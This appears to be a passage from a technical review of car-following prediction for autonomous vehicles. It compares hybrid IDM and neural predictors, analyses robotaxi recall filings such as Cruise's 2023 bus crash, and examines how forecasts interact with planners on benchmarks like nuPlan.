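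The baselines were constant velocity, constant acceleration, the fading acceleration just described, and OIDM, an earlier method by Kreutz and Eggert. OIDM also mixes prototypes, but finds the weights by repeatedly simulating the last few moments until the result matches what the driver did.

In Fischer and Stiller's error graphs, constant velocity did worst. The best networks were more accurate than constant or fading acceleration only after about 2.5 s. The prototype networks beat OIDM on position and speed at every horizon, mainly because OIDM predicted the very next acceleration poorly. Most direct versions did worse than the prototype versions, and the plain and recurrent ones did much worse. The plain prototype network, with its five observations, was as good as the transformer.

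These results support the prototypes, but the comparison leaves out two important baselines. The IDM with the same average parameters for every driver would show how much the individual estimates contribute, and an ordinary trajectory predictor would show how much accuracy a planner loses by using forecasts that take less computation. Fischer and Stiller also don't describe a test set separate from the 20% of the data they used for validation.

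Their networks ran much faster than OIDM, which has to solve an optimisation problem for every estimate. They caution that the times depend on the hardware and the optimiser's settings. They didn't time an ordinary predictor or run a planner, so the saving over thousands of plans is inferred from the design rather than measured. An ordinary network can also process many plans in parallel, which would narrow the difference.

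### What the equation guarantees

With fixed, positive parameters, the IDM meets Treiber and Kesting's minimum requirement, so a wider gap or a faster leader never makes the follower brake harder. The follower also cannot react to a planned manoeuvre before it happens, as it can in conditional prediction.

The other two methods don't guarantee this. A network trained with a penalty can output anything in a situation unlike its training data. In a residual method, unless the designers limit the size of the network's correction, the network may add +4 m/s² when the IDM outputs braking of 4.4 m/s², which cancels most of the braking.

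Even a parameter method keeps the guarantee only if the parameters stay fixed during the forecast, as they do in the Karlsruhe simulations. If the network instead re-estimates them at every step, it might treat a shorter gap as evidence of an aggressive driver and switch from the normal type to the aggressive one when the gap shrinks from 40 m to 35 m. With both cars at 25 m/s, the predicted acceleration would change from −0.7 to +0.8 m/s², so the follower would speed up because the gap had shrunk. *When Context Is Not Enough* notes that researchers often describe the parameters in hybrids as varying with time, when they really vary with the driving situation. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by fitting the IDM to each stretch of following and then relating the parameters to the traffic state and to whether the vehicles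 are human-driven or automated.

A parameter method also keeps the IDM's tendency to overreact to cars that cut in. If an autonomous vehicle moves into the lane 15 m ahead of a normal driver, with both at 25 m/s, the IDM predicts braking at 9.1 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres. Fischer and Stiller removed all lane changes by the follower and all cars without a leader from their data, so the network had little chance to learn how drivers respond to cut-ins. A planner relying on these forecasts would probably avoid many safe lane changes.

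The IDM also has no input for anything beyond the leader. An, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term trajectory prediction method based on highway vehicle-following behavior patterns*, examined one highD recording and found an average gap of 67 m for cars with one vehicle ahead and 58 m for cars with two, at nearly the same speed. They acknowledge that heavier traffic may explain part of this difference. The drone also filmed only 420 m of road, so some cars in the one-vehicle group probably had more traffic ahead, out of frame.

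An and colleagues used such patterns to modify the IDM. They report position errors 92% and 94% lower than the original IDM's for cautious drivers at short distances with two vehicles ahead. These figures come from selected situations, and reductions this large suggest that the original IDM fitted those drivers badly.

### Variation within one driver

A parameter method can account for differences between drivers, but it assumes that each driver behaves consistently throughout the forecast. Fischer and Stiller state this assumption explicitly, and two 2025 studies give reasons to doubt it.

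*A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* divides driving into six regimes, including steady following, braking behind a leader and cruising freely. One network predicts the driver's current regime, and a second uses that prediction to predict the acceleration. The researchers trained the system on three lanes of I-80 in NGSIM and tested it on 185 pairs of cars from a fourth lane. Each model simulated the follower behind the recorded leader. The table gives the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

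| | Acceleration | Speed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.95 m/s² | 1.15 m/s | 6.6 m |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.91 m/s² | 0.90 m/s | 5.1 m |
| LSTM with regimes | 0.61 m/s² | 0.83 m/s | 4.4 m |

This suggests that the same driver responds differently in different regimes, so a single set of parameters will fail when the regime changes. The large gain in acceleration accuracy may not be reliable, though, because in simulations of two lines of eight cars, the version with regimes had a slightly higher acceleration error than the plain LSTM in both lines, although its speed error was lower.

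The regime doesn't explain everything a driver does. In one of those lines, the fifth follower braked suddenly for reasons the leader's motion did not explain. The position error was 5.9 m for the model with regimes, 8.4 m for the plain LSTM and 10.0 m for the IDM. No model that outputs a single acceleration from the gap and speeds can predict such an event, and at best a model could give it a probability.

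*When Context Is Not Enough* models this unexplained part. A driver who brakes a little harder than expected from the gap and speeds will probably still be doing so half a second later. The model therefore adds a random deviation to the predicted acceleration, which persists for a time that depends on the situation. The most common setting for this time scale was about 0.76 s.

The persistence of the deviations strongly affects how large the forecast error can become. Suppose the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² and the follower makes no corrections. If a new deviation occurs independently every 0.2 s, the deviations mostly cancel out, and the speed error after 10 s is typically 0.4 m/s. With the persistence that the model learned, it is about 1.3 m/s. A simulation with independent noise would therefore understate the speed error by a factor of about three.

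In 10 s simulations on highD, replacing independent noise with persistent deviations lowered the recurrent network's error in the gap from 4.5 m to 1.4 m. The same change lowered the error of an IDM with shared parameters from 3.1 m to 2.4 m, so the IDM with persistent deviations was more accurate than the recurrent network without them. Part of the improvement comes from carrying the driver's latest deviation forward into the forecast.

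Some of the gap errors were still much larger than the average. This matters to a planner because a single forecast of a 20 m gap doesn't show whether the real gap will almost certainly be 19 to 21 m or might be 10 m. The Karlsruhe method could estimate this range by sampling several sets of parameters and adding persistent deviations to each. That would require several times as many simulations, but each would still take little compute.

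### Less data and unfamiliar roads

Researchers often justify hybrids by claiming that these models need less training data and generalise better. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

Long and colleagues tested their residual method with 20,000 samples from US 101, each with 5 s of history for four successive cars. When trained on 300 samples, it and a penalty method both beat a plain LSTM. Beyond about 1,000 samples, the differences were much smaller. With the IDM as the equation, the residual method kept its lead up to about 10,000 samples. With their main equation, an adaptation of Newell's model, the residual, penalty and plain networks were about equally accurate at 12,000 samples.

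The equations in this test were poor. The adapted Newell model has a follower copy the acceleration of a car ahead after a delay equal to the distance between them divided by a wave speed, which Long and colleagues fitted at about 4 m/s. A follower 20 m back would therefore respond after 5 s, more than three times the average delay in the Lyft data. The printed version of the IDM has a sign error that shortens the desired gap when a driver is closing in on the car ahead. If the code has the same error, the network had to correct that as well. The hybrid still did well with little data, which is encouraging, although in some of the tests it predicted only the next 0.1 s, over which a car's acceleration hardly changes.

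Needing little training data matters less for predicting ordinary following, because highD alone contains 110,500 vehicles. It matters more for rare events such as hard braking, because even large datasets contain few examples of them. Mo and colleagues' 16.80% improvement for emergency braking suggests this, but they simulated the drivers and limited their braking to 2 m/s².

Most of these studies do not test generalisation to new drivers or roads. Long and colleagues divided their samples at random, so the same car could appear in the training and test data. For their test on real traffic, Mo and colleagues selected the 50 most similar cases of car-following, which removed much of the variation between drivers. *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (2025) tests the residual method on automated cars following other vehicles on a Swedish test track. The IDM already matched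 these cars' accelerations closely, so the network had less to correct than it would with human drivers.

The I-80 study did use new drivers, though on the same road during the same 15 minutes. The plain LSTM, which contains no car-following equation, predicted their positions better than the IDM did. The researchers didn't test a hybrid of the two.

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing on unfamiliar roads. They fitted traditional car-following models to one of three traffic datasets at a time and tested each on all three. Their network, trained on DeepSeek's answers and on none of these datasets, had a total error 10.18% lower than the IDM's. This suggests that general knowledge about driving can carry over between sites. But the network contains no car-following equation, so the result doesn't show that adding one helps.

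*When Context Is Not Enough* warns that its model may not work on roads with different layouts, rules or drivers, and suggests adjusting part of the model with a small sample from the new site. A parameter method should suit this well, since engineers could refit the three driver types and leave the network unchanged. Researchers could check whether hybrids generalise better by training a hybrid and a plain network on highD and testing both on I-24, with and without such an adjustment.

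## The 2023 crash of a Cruise robotaxi into the back of a bus

The tests described so far took place in simulators or on recorded traffic. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then the robotaxi unit of General Motors, ran into the back of a city bus on a public street in San Francisco because it had wrongly predicted how the bus would move.

### From the bus stop to the collision

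Cruise described the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. An articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, was pulling out of a bus stop in front of the car. The car's sensors could detect both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section blocked their view of the front section. Shortly afterwards the bus slowed down. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward in traffic and that the rear section would move with it, so the car began to brake too late.

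Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, a blog post by its chief executive Kyle Vogt, adds that the car hit the bus at about 10 mph (4.5 m/s) and that nobody was hurt. Vogt called the damage minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate. Vogt described the bus driver's behaviour as "reasonable and predictable".

According to the filing, the fault could occur only if the car first saw both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front one, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of that. This may be why Cruise's cars met such buses every day without hitting one. A car that came up behind a bus and never saw its front section would presumably have treated the rear as an ordinary vehicle.

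Cruise had introduced the faulty part of the software on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. It reported the crash to NHTSA the day after it happened and installed an update on all its cars on 25 March. On 3 April it filed a recall of the 300 vehicles that had run the affected versions. The recall formally recorded a repair Cruise had already made, so no car had to go back to a workshop. NHTSA summarised the defect as inaccurate prediction of articulated vehicles "such as buses and tractor trailers", so it was not limited to one model of bus.

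### Trusting the half that was out of sight

Cruise's software sensibly modeled the rear section of an articulated vehicle as following the front. But the joint constrains both sections, so on a straight road they must travel at almost the same speed, and a rear section that slows down is direct evidence that the front has slowed too. The software apparently predicted the rear's motion from an assumed motion of the front, and did not use the rear's measured motion to correct its estimate of the front. A much simpler forecast that extended the rear section's latest measured speed, and updated it several times a second, would have shown the bus slowing.

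The Cruise car was following the bus, and its software failed to predict what the bus would do. Predicting the vehicle ahead is one of the two prediction tasks an autonomous vehicle faces. Because no human follower was involved, the crash provides no evidence that the software misjudged how human drivers follow other cars.

A car-following equation would have helped only if it had received the right input. Suppose the IDM controls a car travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind the bus, with the parameters used earlier but a desired speed of 50 km/h for city driving. If the bus has slowed to 6 m/s and the IDM receives that speed, the car brakes at 2.0 m/s². If the IDM instead receives a predicted speed of 10 m/s, the car holds its speed.

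Cruise did not disclose whether the faulty component was a neural network or a hand-written rule, so the crash is evidence about prediction in a working robotaxi but not for or against learned predictors in particular. It does show a risk in the hybrids discussed above, because an assumption that is nearly always true can override a measurement that contradicts it.

### What a late reaction costs

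Suppose two cars travel at the same speed $v$ and brake equally hard, at a rate $b$, but the follower starts $\delta$ seconds after the leader. Both need a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop once they brake. The follower first travels $v\delta$ at full speed. The gap therefore shrinks by

$$\left(v\delta+\frac{v^2}{2b}\right)-\frac{v^2}{2b}=v\delta.$$

When both cars brake at the same rate, a delay of 1 s at 10 m/s shortens the gap by 10 m, however hard they brake. Formal safe-distance rules include this product of speed and delay, as does the Krauß model's formula for safe speed.

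In the next table, both cars start at 10 m/s (22 mph) with a gap of 12 m, and the leader brakes to a halt at 3 m/s². In the third column, the follower also brakes at 3 m/s². The last column gives the constant deceleration the follower would need to just avoid contact.

| Delay | Gap used up by the delay | Result if the follower brakes at 3 m/s² | Braking needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|---|
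| 0 s | 0 m | stops 12 m behind | 1.7 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | stops 7 m behind | 2.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 10 m | stops 2 m behind | 2.7 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | hits the leader at 4.2 m/s | 3.7 m/s² |
| 2 s | 20 m | hits the leader at 6 m/s | 5.8 m/s² |

The gap shrinks in proportion to the delay, but the braking needed rises faster and faster. A car that can brake harder than its leader can make up for a short delay. With a delay of 2.5 s, it would need to brake at about 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide.

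With a delay of 1.5 s, the impact speed is 9.5 mph, close to what Cruise reported. This match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, not a reconstruction of the crash, because Cruise did not publish the car's speed before braking, the gap, or the length of the delay. The reported impact speed does allow a rough estimate of how much more distance the car needed to stop. If the bus had already stopped, a car that hit it at 4.5 m/s while braking at 3 to 6 m/s² needed another 1.7 to 3.3 m. At an initial speed of 10 m/s, braking 0.2 to 0.3 s earlier would have provided that distance.

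Such a delay barely increases displacement error. After one second, a leader braking at 3 m/s² is only 1.5 m behind where it would have been at constant speed, but a follower that waits that second before braking loses 10 m of room to stop.

### A pickup truck towed backwards

Waymo reported a similar fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck in the central turning lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane beside it. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one.

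Waymo attributed the crashes to incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion when the wheels on its rearmost axle were steered sharply to one side and the pickup persistently failed to track behind the tow truck. Waymo did not describe the path its software had predicted. But in both these crashes and Cruise's, the vehicle ahead was one of two connected bodies and moved in a way the software did not expect. The recall applied to 444 vehicles, which Waymo updated between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

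The second collision deserves more attention than its severity suggests, because two Waymo cars met the same towed pickup and both hit it. Waymo called an encounter with such a tow "exceptionally rare", which is plausible, but a car that did encounter this one may have been quite likely to crash. Cars with identical software tend to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas a second human driver might well have steered around the pickup.

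### Needless braking and the vehicle behind

A predictor can also cause a crash by forecasting a danger that isn't there. The car then brakes, and the vehicle behind may hit it.

In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles, its second recall related to prediction in close-following traffic. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), Cruise wrote that its cars might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. It gave three possible causes: the software might mispredict the path of the road user behind, the sensors might be less precise at such close range, or the car might react wrongly to an apparent risk ahead.

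Of everything in these filings, the first cause comes closest to describing software that misjudged a following vehicle. It still isn't clear evidence about car-following, because Cruise did not say which collisions belonged to which cause, and a wrongly predicted "path" could mean that the software misjudged which side a cyclist would pass on. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) counts eight collisions that may be related, from June 2021 to October 2023. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counts ten crashes to which Cruise's cars contributed. Four of them injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and pedestrians.

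Zoox, another robotaxi company, had two similar crashes in April 2024. Zoox says a test vehicle in Las Vegas braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and an accelerating motorcycle then hit the vehicle from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test vehicle. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the vehicle.

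Braking is usually the wrong response to a threat from behind. If a motorcycle is 10 m behind a car and travelling 5 m/s faster, its rider has 2 s to steer away or slow down. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the rider has 1.3 s, and if the rider doesn't react, the impact speed rises from 5 to about 10 m/s. A good forecast would have to include how the rider responds to the car's braking, which a passive predictor leaves out.

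NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) counts four collisions, three of them with injuries, in a fleet of 258 vehicles. Zoox filed a recall in March 2025, although it had told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, neither problem was a defect.

### Later recalls

No recall filed in 2025 or 2026 appears to attribute a crash to a wrong prediction about a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The nearest case is another Zoox recall, of 270 vehicles, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). It followed a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 that injured nobody. At speeds above 40 mph, Zoox's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into the Zoox vehicle's lane. The Zoox vehicle planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time if the other car stopped instead. The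 other car was entering from the side, so the case has little to do with following. But Zoox's software, like Cruise's in 2023, relied on a single prediction until it was too late to react to what the other vehicle did.

An investigation of the company Avride may yet reveal a crash like Cruise's. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened the investigation in May 2026, lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a human supervisor in the driver's seat. Videos show Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, hitting stationary objects, and failing to slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead. Bad prediction could explain the failures to slow, but the videos would look the same if the car never detected the vehicle ahead, or detected it and planned badly. Avride's recall of 223 vehicles that August,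 described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), concerns only sideways manoeuvres, so it doesn't establish why the cars failed to slow.

Other recent recalls involve different faults. One concerns Waymo cars that entered closed freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*), and another concerns a Zoox vehicle that drove into a smoke-covered fire scene in June 2026.

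### What the filings can show about frequency

A recall filing is good evidence that a fault exists, and it usually gives the conditions, software versions and dates. But because a crash normally prompts the filing, it is poor evidence of how often predictions go wrong. If Cruise's software had made the same error behind a bus that slowed a little later or further away, there would have been no crash, and nobody outside the company would have heard of the error.

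Vogt argued that the fault was exceptionally rare, since Cruise's cars had driven over a million miles without a human driver and had no other collision of this kind. One event is a weak basis for a rate. If such crashes occur independently, one in a million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 180,000 miles to one per 40 million (a 95% interval). The relevant distance was also shorter than a million miles, because that total includes driving from before 12 January, when the fault did not yet exist. The most useful denominator would be the number of times a car followed an articulated vehicle that pulled out and then slowed. Cruise reported that extensive simulation had found similar crashes extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, but it published no figures.

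An earlier Cruise filing does give the number of turns needed to calculate an incident rate. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a Cruise car turning left in June 2022 predicted that a speeding oncoming car would turn right into its path. The Cruise car braked hard, and the other car went straight on and hit it. This was the only such incident in 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. With only one incident, the rate is still uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million.

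NHTSA's crash reports alone cannot be used to calculate crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has urged NHTSA to require standard reporting of miles travelled. The reports also leave out needless braking that causes no crash. When NHTSA asked Cruise for all hard-braking events, it received 7,632, selected by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. Dividing the ten crashes by that number would therefore not give the risk that a needless stop leads to a crash.

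Recall counts are no better a measure of frequency, because they depend partly on negotiation. Cruise filed its 2024 recall at NHTSA's request, though it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. Companies also choose how to describe their faults, and a fault that one company calls "prediction" might be described by another as planning or perception.

A company that says it has fixed a fault is also predicting that the fault will not recur. Cruise determined from its own tests that the bus crash would not recur. Waymo changed its software to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses and declared the repair complete on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date. The agency opened a review of the repair in November 2026.

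## What happens when a predictor is connected to a planner

In the Cruise crash, a wrong forecast of the bus's motion led to a collision because the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, acted on it. The harm a forecast error does with a given planner depends on how far ahead it plans, how often it replans and how much distance it keeps, so a predictor that is good enough for one planner may be unsafe with another.

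### From a forecast to the brakes

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the nuPlan benchmark, describes a common arrangement in which a model predicts the paths of nearby road users and the planner then chooses the best path for its own car given those predictions.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) explains one textbook way to connect a predictor to a planner, the s–t search. The planner fixes the car's path and makes a grid of distance along it (s) against time (t). It blocks every cell in which the car would come too close to another road user's forecast position, then searches the remaining cells for the speed profile with the lowest penalty. Depending on where the blocked cells lie, the car follows the other road user, yields to it, passes ahead of it or stops.

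Suppose an autonomous car drives at 20 m/s, 30 m behind an equally fast leader that starts to brake at 3 m/s². The car's planner brakes if the forecast gap 3 s ahead would be under 5 m with the car holding its current speed. If the predictor assumes that the leader will also hold its current speed, it places the leader too far ahead, and the car starts braking 2.1 s after the leader does. If the predictor assumes that the leader will keep braking at its current rate, the car starts after 1.1 s. To avoid contact, the car then has to brake at 3.6 m/s² in the first case and 2.7 m/s² in the second, because the extra second of delay leaves it about 20 m less room to stop. Frequent replanning limits the effect of the constant-speed assumption, since each new forecast starts from the leader's latest measured speed.

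Early warning matters most when a car cuts in. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) reports that a sensing delay in adaptive cruise control greatly raises the collision risk in aggressive cut-ins, but that anticipating the cut-in by 0.6 s keeps the risk low even in very aggressive ones.

The opposite error makes the car brake needlessly. Suppose the gap is 22 m and the leader brakes at 3 m/s² for half a second, then holds its speed. At the end of that half second, a predictor that assumes the braking will continue forecasts a gap of 3.6 m three seconds later, so the car brakes. If the car had not braked, the real gap would have been 17 m. The assumption that helped in the first example causes the error here, and a vehicle close behind may hit the braking car, as in the Cruise and Zoox recalls.

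When the car needs to merge, the important forecast is the one for the car that would end up behind it. Suppose it drives at 20 m/s and needs to move into a lane where another car is 20 m behind it at 25 m/s. If the predictor assumes that the other driver will not yield, it forecasts that the other car will reach the merging car's bumper after 4 s, so the planner stays in its lane. Yet the other driver could avoid contact by braking gently, at about 0.6 m/s². Most gaps in dense traffic require another driver to yield like this, so the car may wait until its lane ends. Assuming that every driver will yield is a more dangerous error. Fischer and Stiller's parameter method is meant to forecast how other drivers will respond.

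Even a good forecast helps only if the planner uses it well. *Look* tested this with UniAD, a network that forecasts other vehicles' motion as it turns camera images into a planned path. *Look* kept UniAD's detections and forecasts but replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. In a photorealistic simulator, nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. In one scene, UniAD's planner ran into the back of a car driving ahead at 2 m/s, while the best textbook planner followed it. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, so the forecasts in those 31 runs were good enough to drive on.

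### Prediction error compared with driving quality

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether predictors with lower open-loop error make a car drive better. The predictors are now dated, but the experiment is still instructive.

The study selected ten predictors. Four were simple: constant velocity, constant acceleration, and two that look up the most similar recorded trajectories. The other six were neural networks, two of which were too slow to use for driving. The remaining eight predictors supplied forecasts to two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator with real city maps and dense, disorderly traffic that includes cyclists and pedestrians.

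One planner, RVO, treats each forecast as certain and picks a speed that avoids collisions over a short time window. The other, DESPOT, searches many possible futures, allowing for uncertainty and other road users' reactions. Both controlled only the car's speed along a fixed 50 m path, so the task was largely to decide when to slow down for others. The driving score averages three measures, each rescaled to the range of results: safety (how often the car came within 1 m of another road user), average speed and smoothness.

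Tran and colleagues first measured ADE on recordings from the same simulator, so unfamiliar streets cannot explain the results. This error was almost unrelated to how well the car drove with the RVO planner. With the DESPOT planner, predictors with larger errors even tended to drive better, a pattern the researchers dismissed as unrealistic. They then measured ADE during the drives, when other road users were reacting to the car, and found that it correlated much more closely with the driving score.

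The paper attributes 77.0% of the original mismatch with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT, to the "dynamics gap", which arises because a different predictor makes the car drive differently, so other road users respond differently and the future to be predicted changes. These percentages are based on changes in the correlation between error and driving score, where −1 would be ideal. The published changes imply that the correlation went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. Both percentages are uncertain because the study compared only eight predictors. With that few, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.71 in either direction one time in twenty, so the DESPOT result is weak evidence.

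Other changes to the scoring also improved the correlation. Counting the best of several forecasts improved it by 0.70 with RVO, nearly as much as the 0.77 from measuring the error during the drives. Counting only the road users who might affect the car's plan improved it by 0.17 with RVO and 0.20 with DESPOT, which supports scoring leaders and followers separately. The improvements add up to more than 100% of the mismatch, so the 77.0% cannot be treated as a share of a total.

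Bad driving may cause prediction errors as well as result from them, because a car that brakes abruptly probably makes the people around it harder to predict.

Computing time had a clearer effect. DESPOT needs many predictions for each decision, so a slow predictor leaves it less time to search. Tran and colleagues ran the simulation in real time, then at a tenth and a thirtieth of that speed to give the planner more time. The table shows DESPOT's driving scores with five of the predictors.

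| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (network that uses a map) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest recorded trajectory | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

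In real time, the two fastest predictors, which assume a road user keeps its current velocity or acceleration, were clearly the best. With thirty times as much time, the LSTM did better than constant velocity, but constant acceleration was still the best. RVO makes only one round of predictions per step, so its results did not depend on the simulation speed.

These results do not isolate car-following. Tran and colleagues do not report the gaps the car kept or how it responded when the vehicle ahead braked, and programs controlled all the other road users.

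### nuPlan since 2023

The nuPlan benchmark tests planners in 15-second scenes from recorded traffic. The surrounding vehicles either replay their recorded motion or, in "reactive" mode, follow the IDM. *Mosaic* (2026) describes the score as running from 0 to 100 and combining progress, time to collision, comfort and other measures. A serious safety failure, such as an at-fault collision, reduces the scene's score to zero.

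In 2023, PDM-Closed, a planner built on the IDM car-following equation, beat the learned planners of the time. It uses the IDM to generate several candidate trajectories along the lane, simulates each and follows the one that scores best. On Val14, the standard set of about 1,100 scenes, it scores 92.8 in replayed traffic and 92.1 in IDM traffic. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reproduced both figures almost exactly. Look points out that the planner's scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's, which gives it an advantage. In IDM traffic, the surrounding cars also use the same car-following equation as the planner, but PDM-Closed does just as well in replayed traffic.

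nuPlan also has an open-loop test, which compares the planned path with the human driver's. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, list a score of only 42 for PDM-Closed on that test. PDM-Open, a learned relative, scores 86 there but only 50 to 55 in closed loop. Its only inputs are its own car's motion and the path to follow, so it cannot respond to a leader at all.

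Learned planners have since caught up with rule-based ones. The planner in *CaRL* (2025), trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, scored 91.3 on Val14 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic. *Look* lists 94.3 and 92.9 for Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, when hand-written rules refine its output. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports an average of 85.62 over six nuPlan settings for its planner, compared with 84.49 for the rule-based PDM-Closed.

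The differences are larger on Test14-hard, where PDM-Closed scores 75.2 in IDM traffic and *MISTY* (2026) reports 82.2 for a learned planner with a refinement step. But Test14-hard consists of scenes chosen because PDM-Closed did badly in them. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a planner without learned components that reaches 80.5, mainly because it can change lanes and replan its route, which PDM-Closed cannot do. The hard scenes therefore provide little evidence about whether the IDM is a bad way to follow a leader.

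Planners can also score well on nuPlan with simple forecasts. Look's best textbook planner on that benchmark assumed that every other vehicle would keep its current velocity, and it scored 90.4 on Val14 and 79.3 on Test14-hard, both in IDM traffic. A more accurate predictor might have raised those scores, but Look did not test one on nuPlan.

Two groups have replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with learned simulators. Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, and Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model in *nuPlan-R*. The table gives scores on Test14-hard, rounded to whole points.

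| Driver of the test car | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| IDM | 62 | 55 | 57 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| CaRL (learned) | 85 | 82 | – |

Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes rule-based planners look better than they are and learned planners look worse. The SMART results do not support the claim about learned planners, since those in the table lost points too. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues simulated only the vehicles that interact most with the test car and let the rest replay their recorded motion. That favours planners that stay close to what the human driver did, and the recorded human path itself gained 17 points.

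Hagedorn and colleagues also break down the Val14 results by type of scene, which comes closest to showing the effect of car-following. When SMART replaced the IDM, 11 of the 13 planners scored lower in scenes where the car follows a leader along its lane, with PDM-Closed losing 14 points and PlanTF losing 35. All 13 scored lower in scenes where the car stops behind a leader. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute inflated scores in IDM traffic partly to its large gaps and early yielding, and Peng and colleagues likewise found that short times to collision are too rare in IDM traffic. Some of the drop may instead come from faults in SMART, since Wang and colleagues suspect that such networks learn to make leaders brake for no reason.

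A higher nuPlan score does not always mean better driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* finds that reinforcement learning raised the Plan-R1 planner's score but also its peak jerk.

### Constant acceleration in a truck controller

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, October 2026) gives a practical reason to avoid a car-following equation even when it describes the traffic correctly. The paper presents a controller for a truck on a simulated three-lane highway. Every 0.2 s, the controller plans up to five steps (1 s) ahead and carries out only the first, so it needs forecasts of the vehicles around the truck.

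The researchers compared two ways to predict how vehicles would move. One used the Krauss safe-speed rule, which makes each vehicle react to the one in front. The other assumed that each vehicle would keep its current acceleration. The simulator, SUMO, also uses the Krauss rule to drive the traffic, so the first method seemed to have an unfair advantage.

The Krauss rule did worse. The truck's sensors reach 150 m, and the frontmost visible vehicle in each lane has no visible leader. The rule therefore accelerates that vehicle towards its maximum speed, as if the road ahead were clear. The vehicle behind then has more room and speeds up too, so the error spreads back through the line. Holding the frontmost vehicle at a constant speed instead reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

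After 1 s, the error in the predicted position of the vehicle directly ahead of the truck had a standard deviation of 0.22 m with the Krauss rule and 0.09 m with constant acceleration. For vehicles behind the truck in the lane to its left, the standard deviations were 0.44 m and 0.13 m. If the traffic density of 30 vehicles per kilometre covers all three lanes, each lane had on average only 1.5 vehicles within sensor range ahead, and the vehicle directly ahead of the truck was often the frontmost one visible in its lane.

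Hamze and colleagues chose constant acceleration, which is sensible for a controller that looks 1 s ahead, because a vehicle's present acceleration largely determines where it will be after such a short time. It could fail at the longer horizons most predictors cover. If a leader slowing at 2 m/s² stops braking just after a forecast begins, a constant-acceleration forecast puts it 1 m too far back after 1 s but 25 m too far back after 5 s (provided it was going fast enough that the forecast doesn't bring it to a stop). The researchers acknowledge that their forecasts become less accurate at longer horizons and miss lane changes made in reaction to other vehicles. Fischer and Stiller's results fit this, since their networks beat constant acceleration only after about 2.5 s.

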